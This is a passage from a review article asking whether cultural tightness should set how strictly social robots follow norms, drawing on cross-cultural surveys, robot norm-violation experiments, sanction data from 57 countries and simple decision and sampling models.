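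| Asks its owner for missing payment details | 5.35 (1.38) | 5.97 (1.14) |
| Takes the details from past purchases | 4.47 (1.79) | 3.72 (1.98) |

In three of these options, the robot follows a social convention by keeping right, knocking, or not interrupting at the table. Chinese respondents rated all three higher, as their country's tightness would predict. Li and colleagues conclude that in the hallway and at the bathroom door, a robot for Chinese users should have stronger norms and stronger sanctions for breaking them than one for Americans. This conclusion is the closest published work on robots comes to the proposal to set strictness by tightness, but it concerns particular norms and is based on people's answers about robots, with tightness used only to explain those answers.

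The hallway result is weaker support than it looks, because even in China the average rating for keeping right is below 4, the midpoint of the scale, and both groups preferred the robot to give way. If a designer penalized leaving the right-hand side so heavily that the robot held its course against an oncoming person, it would annoy people in both countries. The options also included reasons ("to obey social rules"), so people who gave a high rating may have approved of the reason more than the action.

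The largest difference, over the allergy, probably reflects attitudes to food allergies rather than manners. Li and colleagues note that these allergies are less common in Asia and people there take them less seriously, so Chinese respondents may have seen less danger in keeping quiet. In another scenario the Americans were stricter, insisting more that the robot ask before using payment details. They also gave higher ratings to several options in which the robot follows its owner's orders or a fixed rule. Li and colleagues take this to mean that Americans tended to see a robot as a machine that should obey, while the Chinese allowed it more discretion.

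The circumstances often mattered more than the country. For entering the bathroom without knocking, the kind of emergency (a fire or a burst pipe) explained about 10% of the variance not explained by the other factors, while the country explained about 4%. For keeping right, whether the oncoming person was elderly, disabled or a healthy adult explained 7%, and the country 4%. The allergy scenario was the main exception, as the country explained 39% for the option of keeping quiet.

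Some circumstances mattered in only one country. Chinese respondents wanted more tact when the outfit belonged to the owner (5.40) or a friend (5.63) than when it belonged to a stranger (4.47), while the relationship made no significant difference among Americans. For strangers, Chinese respondents rated honesty at 5.61, slightly above the overall American average. A robot set to be more tactful with everyone in China would therefore be more tactful with strangers than respondents there wanted.

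### Whether the Chinese agreed more

A designer could survey fewer people in a tight country if people there gave more similar answers about robots. Li and colleagues did not test whether they do, but their standard deviations allow a rough check. The standard deviation is smaller in China for seven of the ten options, though by 0.03 or less for two of these, and larger for the other three. Averaged over all ten, it is 1.68 in both countries.

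The agreement index from the 33-nation study gives much the same picture. Random answers on a seven-point scale have a variance of 4. The variance of the actual answers averages 2.84 in China and 2.94 in the United States, so agreement on a single option is

China: 1 − 2.84 / 4 = 0.29

United States: 1 − 2.94 / 4 = 0.26

Both figures are well below the 0.49 for a single statement about one's own country. Part of the disagreement is artificial because people who read about a mild allergy and people who read about a severe one count as answering the same question. The Chinese respondents were also closer to each other in age, which if anything should have made their answers more alike.

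Agreement depended far more on the question than on the country. Americans nearly all agreed that the robot should not keep quiet about the allergy, while the Chinese were divided. A handful of interviews would probably have been enough to establish that norm in the United States, the looser country, but not in China, the tighter one.

### Robots that refuse to act in Japan and the United States

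Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, used versions of the trolley problem. A train with four miners aboard is out of control. A repairman, or in another version a repair robot, can save them by switching the train to a side rail, where it will kill a single miner. Participants first said whether switching the train was morally permissible. They then learned what the repairman or robot had decided, and marked on a slider how much blame the decision-maker deserved.

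The first experiment had 503 Japanese participants, whom the researchers compared with Americans from a study of 2015. The second tested both countries at the same time, with 712 Japanese students and 422 American adults in the final analysis. In this version, saving the four meant opening a chute through which one miner would fall to his death. These are the percentages who called the intervention permissible:

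| | Japan | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairman switches the train | 54.8 | 65.4 | 10.6 |
| Robot switches the train | 64.7 | 73.5 | 8.8 |
| Repairman opens the chute | 39.7 | 56.8 | 17.1 |
| Robot opens the chute | 50.6 | 54.8 | 4.2 |

People in tight societies tend to judge fewer behaviours appropriate, so the lower Japanese figures for the repairman are roughly what tightness predicts. But in the chute version, the gap between the countries shrinks from 17 points for the repairman to 4 for a robot, and a gap of 4 could easily be chance. If that result is right, most of a cultural difference in norms for people can disappear when the norms are applied to a machine. The difference did not disappear in the switch version, but the American figures for that version come from only 127 people in an older study, so the chute result deserves more weight.

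Komatsu and colleagues had predicted that the Japanese would allow the robot more than the repairman. Their explanation, which does not depend on tightness, was that relational mobility is low in Japan, meaning that people there cannot easily leave old relationships and form new ones. This may make them more reluctant to see one person sacrifice another, but a robot has no such relationships.

In the second experiment, the Japanese assigned less blame than the Americans, with an average of 26.6 against 36.5. Tightness would predict the opposite, because punishment is part of what makes a society tight. A general habit of choosing low numbers is unlikely to explain the difference, since the Japanese gave higher ratings than the Americans for how far they would trust the robot and how much it could feel. Age might explain it, because the Japanese were students of about 21 and the Americans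 were on average 37. Blame and punishment also don't always go together, so less blame doesn't necessarily mean less punishment.

The Americans were also more likely to say that opening the chute was permissible, but the difference in blame was largest when someone had opened it. A designer who used the share of people who permit an action to predict how people react to it would have expected the opposite.

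Blame followed a similar pattern in both countries. Participants blamed a robot about as much as a man for opening the chute, but more for leaving it closed (23.7 against 14.3). This difference was not statistically significant among Americans alone. However, among participants who had called the intervention permissible, those in both countries blamed the robot about 17 points more than the man for doing nothing. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people everywhere can easily imagine why a man would hesitate, and so forgive him.

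This pattern matters for a strict robot, which will often do nothing because every useful action would break a norm. Nobody has shown that the pattern extends from mining accidents to late medication. If it does, a robot that delivers medication late because it waited politely behind two visitors could be blamed more than a nurse who did the same, in Tokyo as well as in Chicago. The figures also exclude people who refused to judge a robot morally, some of whom blamed its designers. They made up 19% of the Japanese and 25% of the Americans who read about a robot.

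### The same standards for robots and human carers

Designers commonly assume that whatever is acceptable in a person is acceptable in a robot doing the same job. Jorgenson, Willems and colleagues (2024) point out that this is a hypothesis, and conclude in *Humans and robots are nearly ethically equivalent* that it nearly holds. Earlier surveys by the same group, run from Cincinnati and Hamburg, also found little evidence that people judge what is acceptable and ethical differently for care robots and human caregivers. This doesn't show that the standards are the same, but the result held across several samples and methods.

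Studies of life-and-death dilemmas have found more differences between what people expect of robots and of humans. In two experiments with 316 people, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, found that participants expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person to save several. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments, which found more broadly that people judge machines mostly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. A human porter who blocks the large lift can be forgiven after explaining that it was a mistake, but a robot might not be.

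People care about whom a robot saves as well as how many. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which a robot could save either one innocent accident victim or two people who had caused the accident. Participants judged the robot more favourably if it saved the innocent victim. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same preference. The researchers interpret their results as evidence that people hold robots to a higher moral standard than humans.

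These findings are compatible if standards differ mainly when lives are at stake or when people assign blame. According to Komatsu and colleagues, later American repetitions of the 2015 study found the same norms for humans and robots but still found more blame for a robot that does nothing. The caregiver surveys are more relevant to norms about noise and corridors, and they suggest that a designer can start from norms for people. But some robot behaviour, such as emitting warning tones, has no human equivalent, so the designer has to ask people about the robot directly.

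### Tightness as a predictor of what people want from machines

No published study appears to have used tightness to predict how people expect a robot to behave. Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* that culture in general was "surprisingly absent" from research on the psychology of technology. A few later studies include tightness but address other questions.

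The most recent is *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making* (2026), in which Cerar, Minbaeva and Nell gave hypothetical business decisions to 172 managers in seven countries. Managers in tighter cultures relied more on AI advice, and a government endorsement of AI increased this further. Seven countries is a small sample, and relying on a machine's advice is different from wanting it to obey norms. If anything, people who defer to a machine might challenge it less when it gets a norm wrong.

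*Impact of cultural tightness on consumers' preference for anthropomorphic AI services* reports that tightness reduced customers' preference for human-like AI in public settings but not in private ones. In a tight country, a robot might therefore need to be designed differently for a hospital foyer than for a living room, at least in its appearance and manner.

Larger international surveys explain people's expectations by factors other than tightness. PsyPost's *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* describes a 2026 study of 35 nations that links acceptance of AI in social roles to needs such as autonomy. In that study, 38.1% of people in the Arab-Islamic group of countries accepted an AI teacher, compared with 17.5% in the Nordic group. Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* describes a survey of more than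 10,000 people in 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including doctors and judges. Their fears varied with both the country and the job. Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues (2026) found that more individualist countries were readier for AI, while countries more averse to uncertainty were less ready. Many of the nations in such surveys already have tightness scores, so researchers could use existing data to test whether tightness also helps explain the results.

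### Why two countries are not enough

China and the United States differ in tightness, but also in language, wealth, individualism, experience with robots and how common allergies are. Any of these could have produced the differences that Li and colleagues found. So could differences between the samples, since the Chinese respondents were on average ten years younger and more of them were women. A comparison of two countries cannot show which explanation is right, and surveying 30,000 people instead of 736 would only measure the gap more precisely.

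Both research teams had their questionnaires translated into the second language and back again to catch errors, which reduces the problem of language but does not remove it. Komatsu and colleagues also measured how much participants trusted the robot and what mental abilities they thought it had. The Japanese participants gave higher ratings, but these did not account for the differences in norms. Such checks can rule out only the explanations that the researchers thought to measure.

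Individualism is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Li and colleagues attribute the Chinese preference for tact to collectivism and a concern with face, a person's standing in the eyes of others. Minkov and colleagues say that whether a society is tight in a given domain depends largely on how individualist it is, so a comparison of China with the United States could mistake the effect of individualism for that of tightness.

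Despite these limits, such comparisons are standard in the field. *Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020) reviewed 50 studies of culture and robots. Many compared only two countries, some with about 20 people from each, and the reviewers warned that small samples and inconsistent methods made the results hard to generalise. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) also compares just two countries, Germany and Japan. Both count as tight, so even a large difference between them would be weak evidence about the effect of tightness.

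### A study that could isolate tightness

A better study would ask the same questions about people and robots in many countries. Each participant would rate an action in a particular setting, such as blocking the large lift in a hospital, and chance would decide whether a porter or a robot does it. A simple model of the ratings is

rating = a + b·T + c·R + d·T·R + controls

T is the country's tightness, and R is 1 for a robot and 0 for a person. The effect of tightness is b on norms for people and b + d on norms for robots. If d is zero, tightness affects both equally, and if d cancels b, tightness has no effect on norms for robots and a designer can ignore it. In the chute experiment, with Japan as the tight country and the United States as the loose one, b would be −17.1 percentage points and d would be +12.9, so the effect for robots would be −4.2 points.

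The number of countries limits what such a study can detect. If tightness correlates at 0.5 with the countries' average ratings, researchers need about 30 countries for an 80% chance of finding a significant result. For a correlation of 0.3, they need about 85. They need more countries if they control for wealth, individualism and familiarity with robots, or if neighbouring countries are similar. The survey of everyday norms in 90 societies shows that a study of this size is possible.

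Participants would also have to rate force and punishment separately, and the researchers would compare how much answers vary within each country. The model should include both perceived tightness and norm strictness, since the two are almost unrelated.

Comparing regions within a country, such as China's tighter rice provinces and looser wheat provinces, could rule out some rival explanations more easily. If people in Jiangsu demanded stricter compliance from robots than people in neighbouring Shandong, neither national policy nor a difference between English and Chinese could explain the gap. Comparing only two provinces would have the same weakness as comparing only two countries, so the researchers would need many counties on both sides of the border between rice and wheat.

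An experiment could vary tightness itself. *文化松紧度如何影响消费者行为* (2025), a Chinese review of how tightness affects consumers, covers ways to manipulate tightness as well as measure it. To study robots, researchers could tell half the participants that a hospital has clear rules and enforces them, and the other half that its staff are relaxed, then ask everyone how a robot there should behave. Participants would be assigned at random, so wealth and language could not explain a difference in their answers. The result would be about the tightness of a single hospital, which is closer to what the designer needs to know.

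## Robots that break norms, and how strict compliance should be

A stricter robot makes more late deliveries and takes longer detours. This is worthwhile only if breaking a norm does more harm than following it, and anyone who sets strictness by tightness assumes that a breach does more harm in a culturally tight place than in a loose one. Experiments with robots that break norms show that breaches do harm. The best evidence on how that harm varies with tightness comes from a survey about people who break norms, not robots.

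### A robot that cheats

*The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (Lawrence, 2023), a University of Waterloo thesis, describes an experiment in which 62 people each played a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. The participant and the robot took turns looking for household objects in a laboratory, and participants believed they would earn two dollars for each object they found. The robot seemed to act on its own, but hidden operators controlled much of what it did. The experimenters asked participants to keep their voices down, supposedly because other researchers in the laboratory were analysing sound.

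For half the participants, the robot played fair. For the other half, it broke one norm in each of its last four turns:

- It rammed two boxes with "fragile" stickers to reach an object behind them.
- It kept searching after its time ran out and used up half of the participant's turn.
- It made a loud noise when it found its object.
- It took a cup from the participant's bin and put it in its own, which cost the participant two dollars.

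Technical faults ruled out two people, which left 30 in each group. These are their average scores afterwards:

| Measure (range of the scale) | Fair robot | Norm-breaking robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (5–25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.046 |
| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.0025 |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.042 |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.94 | 17.87 | 0.18 |
| Warmth (5–25) | 13.23 | 13.30 | 0.93 |

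Discomfort rose by about 0.8 standard deviations, and trust and enjoyment fell by about half a standard deviation. The questionnaires produced six scores, including one for general user experience that hardly differed, and only the discomfort result would remain significant after correction for six tests. Data from hand sensors support that result. Among the 25 people with usable data, those who faced the norm-breaking robot sweated more during its four breaches than while they read quietly, and those who faced the fair robot did not. On video, people who faced the norm-breaking robot showed more anger and surprise, but also more amusement. One participant found the collision funny despite being shocked that the robot ignored the label on the boxes.

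Annoyance at losing may explain some of the drop in trust and enjoyment, since the norm-breaking robot often won by one object and the fair robot usually lost. The same people also experienced all four breaches in the same order, so the scores do not show the effect of any single breach.

Participants rated each breach separately. They considered the noise and the theft clearly severe, but when rating how much the breaches bothered them, they put only the theft and the stolen time, which took something from them personally, above the midpoint of the scale. Visitors in a hospital corridor might likewise not mind a warning tone that wakes a patient, so a designer who asked only the visitors would underestimate the harm.

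All the participants played in the same laboratory, so the experiment varied neither the culture nor the tightness of the setting. The experimenters created a local norm with a single instruction about noise, and participants then held the robot to it. A later study could vary the tightness of the setting by telling half the participants that the laboratory enforces the rule and the other half that nobody takes it seriously.

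### Other experiments on norm-breaking robots

Lawrence and a colleague also searched five databases for experiments on robots and social norms, and kept 69 of the more than 3,200 articles they found. In most of the 69, people preferred robots that followed norms. Participants found a robot safer and more polite if it kept a steady pace and did not cut across their path, and they trusted it less if it littered or jumped a queue.

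In one study, however, people liked a robot better when it broke the convention of waiting for a person to start the conversation. In another, a robot seemed less intrusive standing at a fixed spot beside the queue for a lift than joining the queue as a person would.

Findings differ on whether people react more or less strongly to a breach by a robot than to the same breach by a person. When a robot came too close, people compensated less than they did for a human, and viewers of videos tended to dismiss a robot's bad manners as unintentional. Yet a robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors provoked a stronger reaction than a human who cheated. A designer therefore can't assume that people will react to a robot's breach as they would to a human's.

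Very little of this research concerns culture. Lawrence lists four studies under cultural norms, all about robots that conform. In one, Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to trust a robot that made its recommendations indirectly, as Chinese custom favours. The politeness studies hint that culture may matter less, since people responded better to polite robots regardless of culture or language. Neither result shows whether people in tight cultures react more negatively to rude robots than people in loose ones do.

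Swearing could be a cleaner test than cheating because it breaks a norm without taking anyone's money. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) describes an exploratory study of a mobile robot that curses when it makes a mistake. The researchers measured people's discomfort, how competent, warm and funny they found the robot, and how close they felt to it, which allowed for the possibility that breaking a norm makes a robot more likeable. They expected reactions to depend on context, which might include cultural tightness, but their stated aim was to learn what people think of such a robot.

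### What people do about a breach in 57 countries

The survey behind the newer tightness scores for 57 countries was mainly about what people should do when someone breaks a norm. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) gave participants ten scenarios. In one, somebody used up a shared resource. Four showed out-of-place behaviour, such as listening to headphones at a funeral, and five showed someone reacting too harshly, such as answering an insult with violence. Participants rated how appropriate the behaviour was, then rated four responses to it. The researchers based their figure for physical confrontation on two of the harsh reactions.

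| Response | Average rating (0–5) | Correlation with tightness |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2.67 | −0.30 |
| An angry remark | 2.61 | −0.05 |
| Gossip | 2.40 | −0.16 |
| Avoiding the person in future | 2.02 | 0.37 |
| Physical confrontation | 1.80 | 0.50 |

In tighter countries, people approved more of avoiding or physically confronting an offender, and less of doing nothing. The correlations between tightness and approval of angry remarks or gossip could easily be due to chance. If people treat robots the same way, staff in a tight country are more likely to shove a robot that breaks norms, or to avoid it and leave it unused, but no more likely to complain about it. A hospital that judged its robots by the number of complaints would therefore miss the difference.

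These are opinions about what is appropriate, but across countries, approval of a response correlated at 0.40 to 0.60 with how often people said they used it.

Approval of physical confrontation also correlates more strongly with gender equality (−0.72) and median income (−0.67) than with tightness. Tight countries may be harsher partly because many of them are poorer. If so, a rich, tight country such as Singapore would be milder than we would predict from its tightness score.

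*Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* (Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern among 398 people in China, Spain and the United Kingdom. Chinese participants felt more discomfort about uncivil people than British participants did, and reported exerting more social control over them. The researchers attribute this to collectivism, but a comparison of three countries cannot separate the effects of collectivism from those of tightness.

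The severity of a breach affects how people respond to it everywhere. Within a typical country, the less appropriate people found a behaviour, the more appropriate they found an angry remark about it, with a correlation of −0.77. Eriksson and colleagues also found that people in a given country preferred much the same responses to the misuse of a shared resource as to odd behaviour in public. A designer who wants to estimate how people will react to a breach should therefore start with the norm being broken, then adjust for the country.

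*Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* links people's judgements of sanctions to their anger and disgust at the offender, especially in societies that value individual autonomy. The scenarios included a person singing in a library, and it is unclear whether a robot doing the same would make people as angry.

A robot's designer has to consider the harm done by breaking a norm as well as the disapproval it draws. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, define a norm entirely by sanctions, meaning any words or actions that convey approval or disapproval. They call a behaviour normative if people conventionally encourage it or discourage its opposite. By that definition, stopping at the disinfection mat is hardly a norm, because nobody comments when hurried staff walk past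 it. A robot that does the same may still carry an infection into the ward.

### When the robot should comply

With a cost for each outcome, the designer can work out how sure the robot must be of a norm before it complies. Let C be the cost of complying, B the cost of a breach, and p the probability that the norm holds in this setting. If the robot complies, it pays C whether or not the norm exists. If it ignores the norm, it pays B with probability p, so its expected cost is p × B. Complying is the cheaper choice when

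p > C / B

Suppose complying costs 1, and a breach costs 10 in a tight setting and 4 in a loose one. (These numbers are invented, and no study shows that the ratio is anywhere near 10 to 4.) The thresholds are then 0.10 and 0.25:

| Probability that the norm holds | Expected cost of ignoring it, tight | Expected cost of ignoring it, loose | The robot complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 2.4 | in both settings |
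| 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.6 | only in the tight setting |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 | in neither |

With these numbers, tightness changes the robot's behaviour only for norms with a probability between 0.10 and 0.25. These norms have little support. For example, one nurse may have mentioned the norm when nobody else has heard of it. The robot follows any well-established norm in both places, so a designer who knows the local norms well gains almost nothing from knowing how tight the place is.

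The range moves up when complying does more harm. If the medication is urgent and the harm from waiting is 3, the thresholds become 0.30 and 0.75, so the tight setting is now the only one where the robot obeys the norm that has a probability of 0.60. If the harm is 5, the threshold in the loose setting is 1.25, which no probability can reach. The robot then sounds its tone in that setting even if the probability that people object is 1.

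The formula covers both parts of strictness. C / B is how much evidence a robot needs before it obeys, and p × B is the largest C it should accept to obey. A higher B makes the robot stricter in both respects. But C must also include everything that goes wrong when a robot holds back, such as the extra blame that Komatsu and colleagues' participants gave a robot for doing nothing. If people in a tight society also blame a late robot more, C rises with B, and C / B may hardly change.

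### What a robot can learn by watching

*Towards a computational model of social norms* instead uses tightness to predict how people behave. In its model, people try to uphold values their culture recognises, such as dignity, politeness and generosity, in their own eyes and in the eyes of their peers and the public. The researchers expect people from tight cultures to be more likely to do what these values prescribe. They used the model to explain why people behave in apparently irrational ways when they encounter a flower-selling scam on the Spanish Steps.

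That forecast matters for a robot that learns norms by watching people. If almost everyone obeys whatever norms exist, seeing a few people break a supposed norm is strong evidence that the norm doesn't exist.

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that people must keep to the right in a corridor. Without such a norm, half of them would keep right anyway. With it, 95% do so in a tight hospital and 70% in a loose one. The robot then sees two people, one after the other, walk on the left. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the norm exists falls to

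tight: 0.6 × 0.05² / (0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.5²) = 0.01

loose: 0.6 × 0.30² / (0.6 × 0.30² + 0.4 × 0.5²) = 0.35

With the thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25, the robot in the tight hospital stops keeping right while the robot in the loose one keeps doing so, which means the stricter setting produces laxer behaviour. These figures are also invented, and the effect depends on people in tight places being more obedient. Acierno and colleagues did not find greater obedience there when they tested messages about the climate.

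Designers should let a robot infer from people's behavior whether conventions like keeping right matter, but not whether hygiene rules do, because staff may ignore a hygiene rule they believe in.

### Two kinds of tolerance

Making a robot tolerant in a loose setting could mean letting it depart from the norms itself, for example by using the left side of the corridor or sounding its tone when it is in a hurry. It could also mean having the robot accept varied conduct from people, so that it does not correct, report or refuse to serve a visitor who talks loudly. These are independent, so a robot can stay silent at night and never shush anyone, or it can be noisy while reminding visitors to be quiet. The second combination is the most likely to annoy them.

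The decision rule covers only the robot's own latitude. Where a breach costs less, the robot can act on its own purposes more often.

There are different reasons for a robot to accept other people's conduct. Leibo and colleagues argue that societies function despite their members' lasting disagreements about goals because they have ways of preventing and settling conflicts. On this view, a loud visitor and a nurse who wants quiet do not need to share a standard, and a robot that imposed one would be taking sides. The survey of 57 countries also gives little support for robots correcting people. In 31 countries, participants rated doing nothing as the most appropriate response to fairly minor breaches, and a country's tightness was only weakly associated with lower approval of doing nothing. A robot in a tight hospital should therefore probably leave most corrections to the staff, even if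 it follows the norms strictly itself.

Neither kind of tolerance extends to norms against harm. An infection is as bad in Auckland as in Singapore, so the main harm from skipping the disinfection mat doesn't depend on how people react. Even if it did, the harm is so serious that tightness would make little difference. If a breach were rated 1,000 in a tight hospital and 400 in a loose one, the thresholds would be 0.001 and 0.0025, so in both hospitals the robot would stop at the mat on even a slight suspicion that it should. The robot should also raise the alarm if a visitor lights a cigarette next to an oxygen cylinder, however relaxed the ward is.

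People may also want robots to be predictable in situations where they tolerate variety in each other. A nurse can tell from a colleague's glance which way he is about to step, and can ask him why he is on the wrong side. A robot gives fewer such signs, and it can be heavy enough to hurt someone who guesses wrong. People also know roughly how much other people's behaviour varies, but when a robot does something new, they wonder what else it might do. In the Waterloo experiment, participants repeatedly expressed surprise and shock in their comments on all four breaches.

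A robot can be predictable without copying human norms. The robot that stood at a fixed spot beside the lift broke the human norm of queueing, but people could easily learn where it would be. On a ward with loose norms, a robot may be able to follow its own habits if it does so consistently.

### Where strictness does harm

In the cases discussed so far, the worst a strict robot did was waste time. But norms can be bad, and a robot that follows norms will follow the bad ones too. Of seven problems that philosophers of technology have raised with norm-compliant robots, three get worse as strictness increases.

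Norms go out of date, sometimes quickly. Many Europeans gave up shaking hands within a few weeks of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A robot that sees the first people refuse a handshake cannot tell whether they are being rude or are just early to drop the norm. A stricter robot keeps following the old norm for longer. If confidence in a norm halves every year once people start to abandon it, a robot with a threshold of 0.10 will obey it for about 16 months longer than one with a threshold of 0.25, making the norm look more widely accepted than it is.

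People can also keep up a norm that most of them privately dislike because each believes the others support it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. In the 1990s, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many college students were uncomfortable with heavy drinking but thought other students approved of it, and went along. A strict robot adopts a norm on weak evidence, and people then see one more member of the community obeying it. The problem could be worse in tight places, where people have more to fear from admitting they dislike a norm.

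The remaining problem is paternalism, which arises when strictness extends to what the robot demands of people. A company could build a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word. Its users would have to avoid swearing because someone else decided they should, even though their swearing harms nobody. A medical robot that orders patients to lose weight without consulting them would interfere with a more important choice.

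Defenders of strict robots can reply that strictness need not be the same for every norm. The designer can estimate the costs separately, as in this invented example:

| Norm | Cost of complying | Cost of a breach | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the disinfection mat | 0.5 | 100 | 0.005 |
| Sound no warning tones at night | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Keep to the right | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

This robot stops at the mat even on weak evidence that the norm exists, but keeps to the right only if that norm is more likely than not to exist. The penalty for breaching a custom that people keep only out of habit is low, so the robot drops the custom soon after people do. The designer can guard against pluralistic ignorance by asking staff in private whether they would mind a breach themselves, as well as whether they think others would. The robot's right to correct people can be a separate setting that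 is on only for danger.

The reply is good, but someone still has to choose the penalty for each breach. The porters would set a high penalty for blocking the large lift, while a manager who has never pushed a bed might set it close to zero. The reply also makes tightness less useful, because once the designer has estimated the penalties for a particular ward, multiplying them by a national score would count the same disapproval twice. Even as a first guess, the score could mislead about noise and other inconsiderate behaviour, which permissive societies sometimes judge more strictly.

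## How many people to ask about one setting

A designer can learn a ward's norms only from the people who use it. Nurses have little time for interviews, so it would help if the designer could ask fewer of them in a tight culture. That would work only if people there agreed more about the norms in question, and agreement depends on the norm, on who is sampled and even on how the designer asks.

### Listing norms and judging norms

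Malle and colleagues asked about everyday scenes in two ways. In the first experiment, 80 people looked at pictures of places such as a library, a beach, a boardroom and a public toilet. They had a minute per picture to type what people are supposed to do there (prescriptions) or what they are not allowed to do (prohibitions). On average, 77% typed a scene's most common prescription, but only about a fifth typed the tenth most common. Just over half typed the most common prohibition.

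In the second experiment, 100 people judged norms instead of listing them. They saw a picture and 14 actions, one at a time, and pressed a key for yes or no. Seven of the actions came from the lists for that scene and seven from the lists for other scenes. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, give a fuller account of this research, with 119 people listing norms and 350 judging them:

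| | Prescriptions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| People who list a given top-ten norm of the scene | 37% | 27% |
| People who accept a norm from the scene's own list | 95% | 83% |
| People who accept a norm from another scene's list | 51% | 68% |

To list a norm, a person must both accept it and think of it within a minute. If 95% accept a norm and 39% of those think of it in time, 37% list it (0.95 × 0.39 = 0.37). The researchers also counted some related answers separately, such as "serve customers" and "deliver food", which makes agreement look even lower.

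Judging has the opposite bias. About half of the participants accepted prescriptions that came from other scenes. Some of those norms do apply in several places, but some people probably just tend to say yes. The researchers also dropped 17 people who had accepted at most 5 of the 28 norms from the scenes' own lists, assuming they had misunderstood the task or were not cooperating. Including them would lower the 95% figure by four or five points if they were spread evenly over the types of norm. The same assumption could be wrong on a ward, where a nurse who rejects nearly every norm may simply disagree with them.

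Many of the norms a robot needs are prohibitions, which are harder to collect than prescriptions. Participants listed fewer prohibitions and took longer to recognise them (about 1.5 seconds, compared with 1.1 for prescriptions). Malle and colleagues think people recall prescriptions as soon as they encounter a scene, but recall a prohibition only when they consider the forbidden action. If a designer asks a night nurse for the rules of the corridor, she is unlikely to mention warning tones, so the designer has to ask about each thing the robot might do.

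Even then, a yes means little by itself, since 68% of people also accepted prohibitions from other scenes. The designer can add decoys, which are actions that people forbid elsewhere but not here, and check whether the real prohibitions get more yes answers. With a 5% risk of error either way, about ten respondents are enough to tell 95% from 51%, but telling 83% from 68% takes about 85. All these percentages come from the same study, so a difference in tightness cannot explain why prohibitions need eight times as many people.

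The designer can also learn little about one setting from answers about another. Each of the eight scenes had ten top prescriptions, and 87.5% of these 80 norms appeared on only one scene's list. For prohibitions, the share was 46% in the first report and 49% in the later one. These figures probably understate how much carries over between settings, because people accept many norms that they would not have listed, and because a boardroom and a beach share much less than two wards do. For a second ward, a designer could start with the norms of the first and ask which of them do not apply.

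The percentages for single norms are rough because only about 20 people answered each listing question about each picture. If 15 of the 20 list a norm, the true share could be from about 50% to 90%.

### Why agreement saves respondents

Suppose a designer wants to estimate the share of a hospital's staff who would report a norm, to within 5 points either way and with 95% confidence. The number of people to ask is

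n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / 0.05²

where p is the share who report the norm. If p is 95%, n is 73, and if p is 70%, n is 323. Higher agreement therefore saves 250 interviews, and to that extent the case for asking fewer people in a tight culture is right.

However, the formula assumes a large population. If the ward has only 40 staff, the usual correction for small populations reduces the two figures to 27 and 36, so the smaller sample means nine fewer interviews.

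A robot also seldom needs such a precise percentage. It needs to know whether the norm holds, and anthropologists have a model for that kind of question. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, wanted to infer the right answers to questions about a culture when the researcher knows neither the answers nor which informants are well informed. They make three assumptions:

- Each question has one right answer, which is the same for every informant.
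- Informants answer independently of each other.
- Each informant has a fixed competence, D, which is the probability of knowing the answer to any question. This implies that all the questions are equally hard.

Informants who do not know an answer guess. On yes-or-no questions half of the guesses are right, so an informant answers correctly with probability D + (1 − D) / 2. Two informants, i and j, give the same answer with probability

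M = D_i × D_j + (1 − D_i × D_j) / 2

The researcher can observe how often each pair of informants gives matching answers and, with three or more informants, can use this to work out everyone's competence. Answers from more competent people then count for more. Suppose a nurse with a competence of 0.8 says a norm holds and a visitor with a competence of 0.2 says it does not. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the norm holds is now 0.86.

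Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students, who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Competence estimated only from how often the students' answers matched each other's correlated at 0.93 with competence calculated from their actual scores. The answers of four students, including two who performed poorly, were enough to get 37 of the 40 questions right.

They also calculated how many informants a researcher needs. These are the numbers for settling at least 95% of yes-or-no questions, with the share of correct answers that each level of competence implies:

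| Average competence | Correct answers | Informants for 95% confidence | Informants for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 17 | 23 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 11 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 6 | 9 |

If people on a ward in Singapore had a competence of 0.7 and those in Auckland had 0.5, the designer could ask about a third as many people in Singapore. But the designer would have to know people's competence on the norms in question, which a tightness score does not provide.

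### The same people on two questions

The best illustration is in the same article. Weller had asked residents of a Guatemalan town of 21,000 people about 27 diseases. The 24 informants who were asked which diseases are contagious agreed closely, with an average competence of 0.82 and unanimous answers on nine diseases. Another question, about which diseases need hot remedies and which need cold ones, drew so little agreement from 23 informants that the model did not apply, even to the 12 whose answers were most alike. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no coherent set of shared beliefs about which remedies to use.

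Six informants would have been enough to establish the shared answer about contagion, but no number of informants would have produced one about hot and cold. A tightness score for Guatemala, or even for the town, would have been the same for both questions, so it could not have shown this difference.

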